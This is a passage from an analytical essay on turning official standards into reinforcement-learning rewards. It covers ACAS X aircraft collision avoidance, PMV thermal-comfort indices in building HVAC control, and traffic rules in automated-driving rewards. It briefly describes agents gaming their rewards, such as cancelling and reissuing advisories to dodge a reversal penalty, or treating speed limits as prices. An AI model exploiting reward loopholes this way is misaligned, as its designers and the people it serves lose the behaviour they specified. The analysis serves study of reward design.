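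Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of adjustment over fifteen months. In each round, the team set the penalties, computed a new table and tested both the table and TCAS in the same simulated encounters. The main safety measure was the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision when the system is used divided by the probability when it is not.

Other measures covered disruption to air traffic, such as alerts in encounters that posed no danger. The team also measured behaviour that pilots might distrust, such as reversals, which surprise them, and advice to climb toward an aircraft above them, which they are reluctant to follow even when it is the safest course.

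ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure. Where it fell short, the team ranked the faults, then changed the penalties responsible or wrote a new reward term. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but ordered more climbs and descents, which disrupt traffic more than an instruction to level off. The team therefore raised the general penalty for alerts and added another that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one.

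By the ninth round, ACAS X issued 50% fewer alerts than TCAS (the paper's abstract gives 59%) and 28% fewer disruptive ones. Its risk ratio was 1.48%, about 59% lower than TCAS's 3.60%.

The risk ratio adds together near collisions that the system failed to prevent and those that it caused. ACAS X caused half as many near collisions as TCAS, but these made up about 55% of its remaining total, compared with 45% for TCAS, because ACAS X reduced the other kind even more. Holland and colleagues note that analysts usually pay more attention to the near collisions a system causes. The ratio counts both kinds equally, and someone has to decide whether that is right.

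The team's priorities also reflected American airspace. About half of the TCAS alerts recorded around US airports involved aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically under visual separation, so the team worked to reduce those alerts. Controllers and pilots rarely use that procedure outside the United States. But Europe shared the American problem of frequent alerts when aircraft level off at their assigned altitudes.

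Designers also had to stop a system from getting around its penalties. In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022), Cone, Owen and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where much of the work on ACAS X took place, experimented with a version that did learn by trial and error. An agent could avoid the penalty for reversing an advisory by cancelling it and issuing the opposite one a moment later, so the researchers also penalised ending an alert. The designers of ACAS Xa had instead given a small reward for ending an alert, to discourage unnecessarily long ones.

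Cone and colleagues fixed the near-collision penalty at −1 and had a program search between −1 and 0 for values of the other three penalties that would meet target rates for near collisions, alerts and reversals. They used the targets to describe the behaviour they wanted and accepted whatever penalties produced it.

### What RTCA accepted

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X in 2009 and paid for its development. According to the revision notes in the FAA's *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2012), the document originally included seven operational performance goals, which the agency moved to another document in October 2012. Formal work on a standard was due to begin a year later.

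That work took place at RTCA, formerly the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, which develops consensus standards for aviation. Participants in such work include regulators, aircraft and avionics manufacturers, aircraft operators, unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, and the system's designers. RTCA typically publishes collision-avoidance standards jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, so that aircraft from different countries can work together.

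The designers regularly presented safety and alert figures to the committees, which also discussed evaluations by outside groups. The evidence included test flights in which pilots flew 279 scripted encounters during development. A later nine-month evaluation across the United States showed that the designers still had to adjust the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft.

On 20 September 2018, RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard for airborne collision avoidance, nine years after the FAA began formal research on it. The published standard covers the system's required performance and how to test it, and includes the logic as computer code. Technical Standard Order C219 contains the FAA's instructions to manufacturers for implementing the standard. A company must then obtain approval to install the equipment on each type of aircraft.

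*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results that the FAA presented at RTCA for a development version of ACAS Xa. The results cover alerts, altitude crossings and reversals in simulations of real encounters that a US monitoring programme had recorded.

| Measure | Encounters simulated | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions, US traffic model | 5,956,128 | 2.18 per 10,000 | 1.74 per 10,000 | 20% |
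| Near collisions, SAVAL set | 75,173,906 | 4.36 per 10,000 | 3.63 per 10,000 | 17% |
| Near collisions, SA01 set | 100,000 | 411 per 10,000 | 187 per 10,000 | 54% |
| Alerts | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Altitude crossings | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversals | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

ACAS X did better on every measure, but the safety gain varied widely. The 54% comes from a set in which near collisions were at least ninety times as common as in the other two. On the US model the gain was 20%, well below the 59% that Holland and colleagues reported in 2013. The test conditions may have differed, or later tuning may have given up some safety for fewer alerts, but the percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

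### Searching for failures

Average results can hide rare failures, so Lee and colleagues, members of the ACAS X validation team, used reinforcement learning to train a second program to make prototypes of the system fail. This program influenced how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. It was rewarded for near collisions and penalised for large distances between the aircraft and for improbable manoeuvres, so training pushed it towards the system's most likely failures.

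The program found a near collision in 18 of 100 searches with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. These figures are not failure rates, because the two-aircraft searches started from situations likely to go wrong and the program then looked for the worst outcome. Many failures required very unusual flying, such as a pilot first manoeuvring hard against the advisory. When Lee and colleagues ran ordinary random simulations of two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time, they found no near collisions.

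One of the three-aircraft failures involved the messages aircraft exchange to avoid all moving in the same direction. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In this case, all three received conflicting messages, so they all stayed level and none avoided the others. The developers of both ACAS X and TCAS already knew of the problem and were working on it.

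Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which only one system prevented a near collision. They found 28 in which only TCAS did and 39 in which only ACAS X did. In some of the 28, ACAS X alerted later than TCAS. Waiting spares pilots many unnecessary alerts, but it can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. A designer could make ACAS X alert earlier in such cases, but pilots would then receive more alerts in ordinary flight.

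This kind of search can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, explain that a direct proof is infeasible because the core table has 29,212,664 regions between which the system interpolates, which produce at least half a trillion cases.

They instead prove that certain regions around the other aircraft are safe. If the model's assumptions hold and every permitted way of following an advisory keeps the aircraft inside such a region, a near collision cannot happen. Earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft flew in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues let the other pilot manoeuvre too, but they must limit how sharply, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. These proofs came three years after RTCA's decision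 and apply to an advisory from the table only if it passes the safe-region test.

### The direction of approval

The legal proposals in the previous section start with an official rule and try to turn it into a reward. With ACAS X, the reward came first, and the committee then reviewed the behaviour it produced. If the members objected to something, the designers could change the weights and return with new results.

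The official numbers were limits on safety results. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, requires systems equivalent to TCAS to achieve a risk ratio of 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such system and 0.04 when it does. Katz and colleagues tested a design against these limits that told aircraft to speed up or slow down instead of turning or climbing. The idea appealed to air taxi planners, who want their vehicles to stay on approved routes. On its own, the design missed both targets, so the limits could rule it out without prescribing any reward weights.

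The rule that ACAS X must match TCAS was probably stricter than ICAO's requirements. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it and 62 when both do. Those factors correspond to risk ratios of roughly 0.13 and 0.02, already better than ICAO requires.

Approval in this order avoids a weakness in the argument from democratic authority. A designer who copies a limit written for people has to explain why the public's acceptance of it extends to a machine, but here RTCA and the FAA examined the machine itself. Their review also covered the trade-off between safety and nuisance, because the effects of the weights were visible in the numbers of near collisions and alerts. This kind of approval has to be renewed when a system is modified, since the FAA and its counterparts review the modified version too.

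It is less clear how much democratic authority the review had. Congress required airliners to carry a collision-avoidance system, but experts from agencies and industry decided how many false alarms were worth tolerating to prevent one near collision. Katz and colleagues list the FAA, a European air traffic research project, potential vendors and pilot associations among the groups whose needs the tuning should meet, but they do not list passengers. They do want the flying public to accept such systems, but they describe that process as less formal, mostly explaining how a system works and fixing problems before trust declines.

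The case for the approval therefore rests more on results than on participation. Pilots' unions took part and partly represented passengers, since pilots face the same risk of collision. The residents of Emeryville in the freeway scenario had no comparable representative. But false alarms also disrupt pilots' work, so pilots might accept slightly more risk than passengers would in exchange for fewer false alarms. The FAA's position was also awkward, because it paid for the system, helped set the standard and then approved the equipment. The outside evaluations and European involvement partly offset this.

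The arrangement helps auditors a good deal, though reading the table does not, because it consists of millions of unexplained numbers. The near-collision definition and the performance measures are explicit, and many of the models that generate test encounters are public. Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X without access to its inner workings. Checks can continue once the system is in service, because aircraft automatically broadcast every advisory, and regulators and researchers collect the data. Auditors also need the standard itself, which they may have to buy, as is common with private standards bodies.

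Few designers could easily repeat this process. ACAS X deals with about the last minute before a possible collision, chooses from a short list of instructions and aims to prevent a harm that everyone involved wants to avoid. Its designers had nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States and recordings of more than 100,000 TCAS encounters. They also had an existing system to improve on and a regulator with the expertise to test the new one and the power to reject it. Even then, tuning could correct only the faults that someone had thought to measure or happened to notice. In the freeway scenario, officials started measuring diesel traffic only after the controller had begun to obstruct it.

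The process was also slow, and acceptance did not quickly lead to the replacement of TCAS. Seven years later, Katz and colleagues still describe TCAS as the system regulators require, and they expect it to remain in use well after ACAS X is introduced. They do not say how many airliners carry ACAS Xa. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., ending nine years without a mid-air collision involving a jet airliner worldwide. TCAS performed as intended, and Katz and colleagues see the accident as evidence of the need for ACAS Xr, a planned version that would extend protection to helicopters.

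## Thermal comfort standards in rewards for building control

The committee that accepted ACAS X could examine the system's behaviour before approving it. Building controllers, which run heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), rarely get such a review. Their designers take a comfort formula or temperature limit that a standards body has already published, write it into the reward and train the system themselves. The reward usually balances energy use against occupants' comfort.

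Two consensus standards dominate the field. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes ISO 7730. ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, publishes Standard 55. Both standards use the Predicted Mean Vote (PMV), an index that the Danish engineer Povl Ole Fanger set out in 1970.

### How the index works

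PMV predicts the average rating a large group of people would give if asked how warm they felt, on a seven-point scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). The formula takes six inputs: air temperature, the temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. It uses these to estimate how much heat a body produces and how much it loses. PMV is positive if the body produces more heat than it loses and negative if it produces less.

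People in the same room disagree, so ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2005) adds a second index, the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD):

PPD = 100 − 95 × exp(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²)

Anyone who would vote −3, −2, +2 or +3 counts as dissatisfied. Even at a PMV of 0, the formula predicts that 5% of people will be dissatisfied. This rises to about 10% at ±0.5, a quarter at ±1 and three-quarters at ±2.

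The predicted spread of votes comes from experiments with 1,300 subjects. A committee can learn from such data that a PMV of 0.5 leaves about one person in ten uncomfortable, but it has to judge whether that is acceptable. An ISO technical committee on ergonomics drafted the standard, and at least 75% of the national bodies that voted had to approve it before publication. In an earlier edition, ISO (1994) described its comfort limits as recommendations and allowed users to set wider ones.

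### Whose comfort it predicts

Fanger relied largely on college-age volunteers in climate chambers. Building-comfort researchers Brager and de Dear describe Standard 55 as a product of similar laboratory tests, with the limited aim of finding the best settings for fully climate-controlled buildings. Critics complained that the standard treated everyone alike apart from their clothing and activity. ASHRAE later added an adaptive model, in which the comfortable temperature rises with the outdoor temperature. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives the comfortable temperature as 0.31 times the recent average outdoor temperature, plus 17.8 °C. The result is 20.9 °C when the outdoor average is 10 °C, and 25.6 °C when it is 25 °C.

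PMV is much less accurate in ordinary buildings than its place in the standards might suggest. In the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, the largest collection of field surveys, it matches an occupant's actual vote only about a third of the time. This is a harsh test of an index that predicts averages, but accuracy for individuals matters because a controller may serve a room with only three people in it.

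ISO describes the 2005 standard as applicable to "healthy men and women" and refers readers elsewhere for guidance on people with disabilities. Its fit for women is doubtful, though. In *Energy Consumption in Buildings and Female Thermal Demand* (2015), Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt report that the usual values for metabolic rate, the heat a body produces, are based on an average man and may overestimate women's by up to 35%.

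An error of 0.2 met in the assumed metabolic rate can change the predicted comfort substantially. In a room at 24 °C with 50% humidity, hardly any draught and people in light summer clothes, ISO's equation gives a predicted mean vote (PMV) of about −0.2 at the usual office rate of 1.2 met, with 6% of people dissatisfied. At 1.0 met, the PMV falls to about −0.8 and the dissatisfied share rises to 17%. A controller that assumes 1.2 met for everybody would have no reason to turn the cooling down.

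But *Thermal Comfort*, a chapter of ASHRAE's engineering handbook, reports that people from very different climates and cultures choose very similar temperatures when their clothing, activity, humidity and air movement are alike. If so, the formula may be sounder than the inputs designers give it.

### PMV inside a reward

Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, put the index directly into a reward function. They trained an agent to manage five simulated homes, each with an air conditioner and a battery, in a research environment called CityLearn. The agent acted once an hour, and its reward was

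r = α × energy + β × comfort + γ × grid

The energy term rewards low electricity use, and the grid term penalises use when power is expensive. The comfort term is 1 − |PMV|/3, so it equals 1 in a neutral room and 0 in a very hot or very cold one.

Zaregarizi and Yavari compared this reward with three others and with CityLearn's built-in controller, which follows fixed rules. They trained a controller on each reward five times, using different random seeds, for 50,000 steps (about 5.7 simulated years) per run. The table gives average results as multiples of the rule-based controller's, and lower is better. Ramping measures how sharply electricity demand changes from one hour to the next.

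| Controller | Weights (energy / comfort / grid) | Comfort term | Cost | Carbon | Electricity | Ramping | Daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | none | Fixed rules | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hand-made reward | 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.20 | Distance from a set-point range | 1.112 | 1.092 | 1.032 | 1.548 | 0.963 |
| Energy only | 1.00 / 0 / 0 | None | 1.350 | 1.262 | 1.204 | 2.361 | 1.455 |
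| Naive comfort | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | Distance from 21 °C | 1.403 | 1.301 | 1.242 | 2.466 | 1.494 |
| PIRS | 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.20 | PMV | 1.150 | 1.134 | 1.081 | 1.775 | 1.063 |

PIRS clearly beat the energy-only and naive rewards on every measure. Zaregarizi and Yavari credit the physics in PMV, but the three rewards also weighted their terms differently. The grid term had a weight of 0.20 in PIRS, 0.10 in the naive reward and zero in the energy-only reward. Because this term discourages energy use at expensive hours, its larger weight in PIRS could well account for some of the smoother demand.

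Only the hand-made reward had the same weights as PIRS, and on average it did better than PIRS on all five measures. Zaregarizi and Yavari say that the two match on cost and carbon to within one standard deviation, which reflects how much the five runs varied. The gaps are 0.038 for cost and 0.042 for carbon, slightly larger than the PIRS standard deviations of 0.035 and 0.034. With only five runs, it is fair to say that the official formula brought no improvement.

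The rule-based controller was cheaper than every learned one, by 10% in the closest case. Zaregarizi and Yavari attribute this to the short training and do not claim to have beaten the rule-based controller.

None of the five measures concerns comfort, and the comfort term had a serious flaw. The simulation did not give the agent the indoor air temperature, so Zaregarizi and Yavari used the outdoor temperature instead. They concede that this exaggerates discomfort in midsummer and midwinter. ISO restricts the index to air temperatures between 10 and 30 °C, and outdoor temperatures are often outside that range.

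Worse, an agent cannot change the weather. Zaregarizi and Yavari fix the air speed, activity and seasonal clothing, but do not say where they got the temperature of the surrounding surfaces. If that also followed the weather, the comfort term added the same total to the score whatever the agent did. It could make learning noisier, but it could not favor one way of running the homes over another. They defend the comparison with the hand-made reward by saying that both rewards used the same stand-in, but that means both comfort terms measured the weather.

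Zaregarizi and Yavari still consider PMV easier to interpret than a hand-made range, and anyone can indeed look up the formula. But they call their own signal a proxy "rather than a fully auditable indoor PMV estimate". An auditor who checked only that the code used ISO 7730 would have missed the problem, because the code applied the correct formula to a temperature measured in the wrong place.

### A misquoted limit

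According to Zaregarizi and Yavari, ISO's Category A requires a PMV within ±0.5. The 2005 edition, which they cite, sets out three categories in an annex:

| Category | PMV limit | Predicted dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| A | ±0.2 | Under 6% |
| B | ±0.5 | Under 10% |
| C | ±0.7 | Under 15% |

So ±0.5 is the Category B limit. It is also the general limit in Standard 55, which may explain the mix-up. "Requires" is also too strong, because ISO labels the annex informative, meaning it contains examples, not obligations.

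The slip did not affect the training, because the PIRS reward has no category limit, but it would affect an audit. Suppose a landlord has promised Category A and the offices run at a PMV of 0.4, at which the formula predicts that 8% of people will be dissatisfied. An auditor who took the limit from the paper would pass the building, although it belongs in Category B. The designer's documents would match the auditor's checklist, so nobody would have a reason to look further.

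The auditor also needs the right edition of the standard. ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025) replaced the 2005 text before Zaregarizi and Yavari published. The new edition corrects the program for calculating PMV and drops the sections on long-term evaluation, adaptation and diversity. Guidance on national or geographical differences is now in a separate technical report.

Occupants may be no less satisfied if a building misses Category A. *Are 'class A' temperature requirements realistic or desirable?*, by Arens, Humphreys and colleagues, used three databases of occupant surveys to compare the three classes. People in offices in the tightest class were no more satisfied than people in the others, though a narrow temperature range takes more energy to maintain. A designer who adopts the strictest official limit to be safe may therefore use more electricity without satisfying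 occupants any better.

### Why the temperature settles at the limit

Many building rewards use a temperature band instead of PMV. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) uses a band from 20 to 26 °C. The comfort penalty is zero inside the band and grows by one for every degree outside it.

For a single room, and with the scaling constants set to 1, their reward is

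r = −w × P − (1 − w) × c(T)

Here w is the weight on energy, P is the power used in kilowatts, and c(T) is how many degrees the room temperature T is outside the band.

In an invented example, it is 36 °C outside and each degree of cooling takes another 0.2 kW, because heat leaks in faster when the room is cooler. Then P = 0.2 × (36 − T). Between 20 and 26 °C, letting the room warm by one degree saves 0.2 kW and incurs no comfort penalty. The reward therefore rises by 0.2w per degree up to 26 °C, and no term favours the middle of the range.

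Above 26 °C, each further degree still adds 0.2w to the reward but now also subtracts 1 − w. The agent stays at the limit unless 0.2w > 1 − w, which happens when w is above about 0.83.

| Room temperature | Power | Reward with w = 0.5 | Reward with w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 °C | 2.6 kW | −1.30 | −2.34 |
| 26 °C | 2.0 kW | **−1.00** | −1.80 |
| 27 °C | 1.8 kW | −1.40 | −1.72 |
| 30 °C | 1.2 kW | −2.60 | **−1.48** |

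With equal weights on energy and comfort, 26 °C scores best. With 90% of the weight on energy, the agent chooses the highest set-point allowed, which is 30 °C in Ziadi and colleagues' design. It never chooses an intermediate temperature such as 27 °C, because both the energy saving and the comfort penalty grow linearly. For the same reason, the room goes down to 20 °C in winter.

Real rooms fluctuate, so an agent aiming for 26 °C would sometimes overshoot. Suppose that the size of the fluctuations does not depend on the target. Raising the target slightly then saves energy all the time but adds to the penalty only while the room is above the limit. The best target is the one at which the two effects balance, and there the share of time spent above 26 °C is

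p = 0.2w ÷ (1 − w)

With equal weights on energy and comfort, the agent maximizes its reward by letting the room exceed the limit 20% of the time. Reducing the energy weight to 0.1 lowers this to about 2%, and reducing it to 0.01 lowers it to 0.2%. The weight therefore determines how often the occupants get the conditions the band describes.

Simulations show much the same behaviour. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024) trained controllers for a data centre using a temperature band of 18 to 27 °C, taken from a different ASHRAE standard, which protects computers rather than people. In a hot climate, one learned controller kept the rooms closer to the upper limit than the rule-based controller did and used much less power. It often exceeded the upper limit, though by less than 0.7 °C, and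 never fell below the lower one. Manjavacas and colleagues interpret this as the agent accepting more risk to save energy.

In Ziadi and colleagues' simulation of eight small houses in Morocco, one learning algorithm cut energy use by 27.6%, but at least one house was outside the comfort band 37.8% of the time. Another algorithm reduced that time to 15.4% but cut energy use by only 2.4%. The rule-based controller had the most time outside the band, 46.6%, partly by design, since its settings for unoccupied periods are 18 and 27 °C.

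A designer can avoid the flat stretch by penalising any distance from neutral, as PIRS does. The agent then has an incentive to keep the room at a PMV of 0 if the comfort weight is high enough. But this penalty discards the tolerance the committee agreed on and rewards the kind of tight control that Arens and colleagues found no benefit in.

### The price of a degree

A comfort standard gives the designer only a temperature range, and researchers interpret that range differently. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report Standard 55 as fixed temperatures of 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer. Manjavacas and colleagues, who cite ASHRAE for their office controller's settings, score comfort against a range of 23 to 26 °C from June to September and 20 to 23.5 °C for the rest of the year. The comfort zone in Standard 55 depends on clothing, activity, humidity and air speed.

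The studies disagree far more about the weights.

| Study | Comfort measure | Weight on energy | Weight on comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaregarizi and Yavari | PMV, no limit | 0.60 (and 0.20 on the grid) | 0.20 |
| Manjavacas and colleagues, main runs | Seasonal bands; 18–27 °C in the data centre | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Yu and colleagues | 18–24 °C | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ziadi and colleagues, safety test | 20–26 °C | 0.01 | 0.99 |

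Comfort counts for a third as much as energy in the first row and 99 times as much in the last. These figures are not strictly comparable, because each team also scales kilowatts and degrees differently. Manjavacas and colleagues chose their scaling constants by experiment, which amounts to a second set of weights, and they conclude that the right balance "depends entirely on the problem". None of the teams took its weights from ISO or ASHRAE, and neither PMV nor a temperature band defines how many kilowatts a degree is worth.

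The choice of energy weight can change which controller looks better. Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, trained agents for five cities with an energy weight of 0.1, then scored the same behaviour again with other weights. The agents had used extra energy to improve comfort. In London and New York, the default settings scored higher than the agents once energy made up about half of the weighting. In Beijing, Hong Kong and Singapore, where the comfort gains were larger, the agents kept scoring higher up to a larger energy weight.

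Each of these numbers reflects somebody's interests. A landlord who pays the electricity bill would probably choose a higher energy weight than the tenants in the warmest room. Designers could use Shi and Knox's method to ask both parties to compare outcomes, but citing Standard 55 would not settle their disagreement.

### Making the band a hard constraint

If the designer treated the band as a hard constraint, as O'Keefe and colleagues treat law, they would not have to decide how much energy a degree is worth. In the invented room, the agent would still choose 26 °C but could go no higher. If the committee meant what it wrote, 26 °C is acceptable, and the agent is working correctly when it saves energy by staying there.

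A controller cannot always satisfy a comfort constraint. During a heatwave, an air conditioner may run at full power while the room keeps getting warmer, and ISO acknowledges that conditions cannot always stay within the recommended limits. A designer can easily forbid set-points above 26 °C, but that rule, like the freeway controller's bounds on acceleration, limits only what the agent requests. The designer also has to decide whether the constraint applies to empty rooms.

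Proving that a learned controller will stay in the band is harder still. Ziadi and colleagues tried to do this by recording many situations and the room temperatures that followed. They then estimated how much the next temperature could differ in a situation that fell between the recorded ones. Their estimate, which allowed for weather, occupants and the agent's own reactions, was just under 1 °C. If every recorded temperature is at least that far inside the band, the temperature should also stay inside it in the situations between them.

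Ziadi and colleagues could certify only a policy that they had retrained with 99% of the weight on comfort. With more weight on energy, the agent moved closer to the limits and became too erratic for the proof. The guarantee therefore still depended on how comfort and energy were weighted. The certified policy kept all eight houses between 20 and 26 °C for a simulated year, but the paper does not report how much energy this took.

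The safety buffer alone increases electricity use. In the invented room, staying a full degree inside the limit means holding 25 °C, which takes 2.2 kW instead of 2.0, an increase of 10%. The proof also depends on how sensitive the houses are to each influence, which Ziadi and colleagues estimated from the largest effects in their simulated data. A real house could react more strongly than anything in that data, and the buffer would then be too small.

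## Traffic law in rewards for automated driving

Traffic rules are legally binding, unlike standards for comfortable room temperature, so driving even one kilometre per hour over the speed limit breaks the law. Legislatures and ministries make the rules, the police enforce them and courts interpret them. The rules therefore have a better claim to democratic authority than a comfort standard. Many of them also contain numbers, which should make them easy to put into a reward.

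### Scoring a safe distance

Germany's road traffic regulation, the StVO, requires drivers to leave enough room to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but it doesn't specify the distance in metres. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) turned this rule and two others into rewards. They expressed the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that have to hold over time. The logic gives each rule a robustness value, which measures how far a car's path is from breaking the rule. The value is positive if the car obeys the rule and negative if it doesn't.

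An invented example uses the standard physics of braking. If both cars can brake equally hard, the gap the following car needs is

d = v × t + (v² − u²) ÷ 2b

Here v is the car's own speed, u is the speed of the car in front, t is the reaction time and b is the braking strength. A car at 25 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and brakes that slow it by 8 m/s every second, needs a gap of 26.6 metres. The robustness is +13.4 if the actual gap is 40 metres and −6.6 if it is 20 metres. Robustness penalises a gap of 5 metres much more than one of 26 metres, whereas a yes-or-no score would treat them alike.

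When a rule has to hold all the time, the logic scores the whole path by its lowest value, which is set by the worst moment. The German rule also has an exception for when a car cuts in, which gives the driver behind a set time to restore the gap. Huang and colleagues wrote this exception into the formula.

The German rule states a purpose instead of a number, so the required gap can be adjusted for a new kind of driver. In the example, a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need 51.6 metres, almost twice as much as the machine. California's three-second advice is the same for both. But under the German rule, the designer chooses the reaction time and braking strength, and optimistic choices shorten the gap that counts as legal. As with PMV, an auditor would also have to check these inputs.

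Huang and colleagues combined learning with a conventional motion planner, which generates possible paths for the next two seconds and picks the one with the lowest cost. On its own, such a planner cannot detect a violation more than two seconds ahead, and by the time it can, it may be too late to avoid the violation. For example, a car overtaking a long truck may reach a no-overtaking sign before it can return to the right-hand lane. The researchers therefore trained a critic, a neural network that estimates future reward, and added its estimate to the planner's costs.

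The reward gave robustness a weight of 10 and progress towards the destination a weight of 8. Neither number comes from the StVO. Huang and colleagues also ranked the three rules, with safe distance at the top, but they trained a separate critic for each rule, so training never required weighing one rule against another. Anyone who combines the critics in one car has to choose weights for them.

The researchers used 100 scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. None of the recordings contained a no-overtaking sign, so they added one to each. For the safe-distance rule, the critic learned to predict about 90% of the variation in future reward. It also marked larger areas behind other vehicles as risky than the robustness value alone did. For the no-overtaking rule, the critic reacted about 70 metres before the sign, compared with 50 metres for a planner without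 learning.

These results show that the critic can predict trouble, but Huang and colleagues don't count violations, so it's unclear how often the car broke the law. In the safe-distance training, the average reward fell early on from about 300 to 150 and stayed there. Predictions were also unstable for the third rule, which forbids driving faster than traffic in the lane to the left. The researchers left out some of that rule's legal exceptions because the recordings lacked the necessary road markings, so their version was stricter than the law.

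### Training on the Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) count traffic rule violations in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. Their vision-language-action model takes a camera image and written information about the car and produces throttle and steering commands. They first trained it to imitate an automated expert driver on about 20,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. They then refined it with reinforcement learning, using three sets of rules from the UK's Highway Code.

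Rule 125 covers adapting speed to conditions, Rule 126 covers keeping a safe distance, and the third set, which Dagda and colleagues call Rule H, covers giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. A second model extracts facts such as "wet road" from the image. The program uses these facts to determine which rules apply, predicts where each possible action would take the car, and scores each applicable rule +1 if satisfied and −1 if not. The reward is the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for the share of rules satisfied, minus the squared difference between the model's action and the expert's.

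The best of three training methods raised the share of checks that the model passed from 92.9% to 97.6% overall, but results differed widely between rules.

| Rule | Score after imitation | Score after rule training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Safe distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Giving way | −1.00 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.80 means the car was still too close in about one in ten of the images where the distance rule applied. When trained only by imitation, the model never slowed down when it should have given way. It also kept to a safe speed on icy roads only 43.6% of the time, because the expert it copied drove too fast on ice. Rule training fixed both problems. An external rule has the advantage that it can correct bad habits a system learns by copying drivers.

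The evidence is limited because Dagda and colleagues tested predicted actions on about 3,600 stored images, where an action could not change what the car encountered next. The perfect score for giving way also looks fragile. When they removed the speed rule from the reward and retrained, violations of the giving-way rule rose from zero to 5.4%, although that rule was still in the reward. Removing the distance rule raised them to 4.4%.

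The Highway Code doesn't supply the numbers either. Rule 125 advises drivers to adapt their speed, but Dagda and colleagues chose the speed thresholds for ice, rain and poor visibility. Because the reward averages the scores of the rules that apply, breaking one rule lowers it by 2.05 if no other rule applies, but by only 0.68 if all three do. Suppose that the expert is at full throttle and the only way to obey the rule is to use none, which lowers the reward by 1 for departing from the expert. Obeying then earns the higher reward if one rule applies, but breaking the rule earns more if three do. Averaging can therefore make a duty to a pedestrian count for less because there is also a car in front, which no legislature intended.

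### How a prohibition becomes a price

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that none of the driving rewards it surveyed strictly enforced speed limits. Designers who included the limit as a rule penalised speeding according to how far the car exceeded it.

Suppose a reward gives one point for every km/h of speed and subtracts 0.05 times the square of the excess over the limit. Driving e km/h too fast then gains e points and loses 0.05e². The net gain is largest when e is 10, so a well-trained agent would drive at 110 km/h in a 100 km/h zone whenever the road was clear. Doubling the penalty reduces the excess to 5 km/h, and multiplying it by ten reduces it to 1. No finite weight brings it to zero, because the penalty for the first fraction of a kilometre per hour over the limit is almost nothing. With a flat penalty for any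 speeding, an agent already over the limit would lose no more points by going faster.

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguishes a sanction, imposed for doing something forbidden, from a price, paid for doing something permitted. A reward term cannot express this difference, because it consists only of an amount. If a legislature forbids driving at 110 km/h on a road, a reward function that penalizes that speed still allows it for any agent that gains enough from it. A designer who cites the statute has kept its number but dropped the prohibition that the legislature voted for.

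Legislatures also set fines for unlawful acts, so a designer might take the weight from those. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) considered this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and found several obstacles. Legal penalties include money, time in court and time in prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. They also leave out the harm a violation does to other people. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, which would at least put all the parts in the same unit.

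A traffic fine is usually the wrong size for a penalty in a reward function. Suppose speeding saves the passengers time worth €2 per trip, the fine is €100 and the police catch one speeding trip in a hundred. The expected fine is only €1, so the agent speeds. The legislature set the fine for human drivers, many of whom also worry about losing their licences or think they ought to obey the law.

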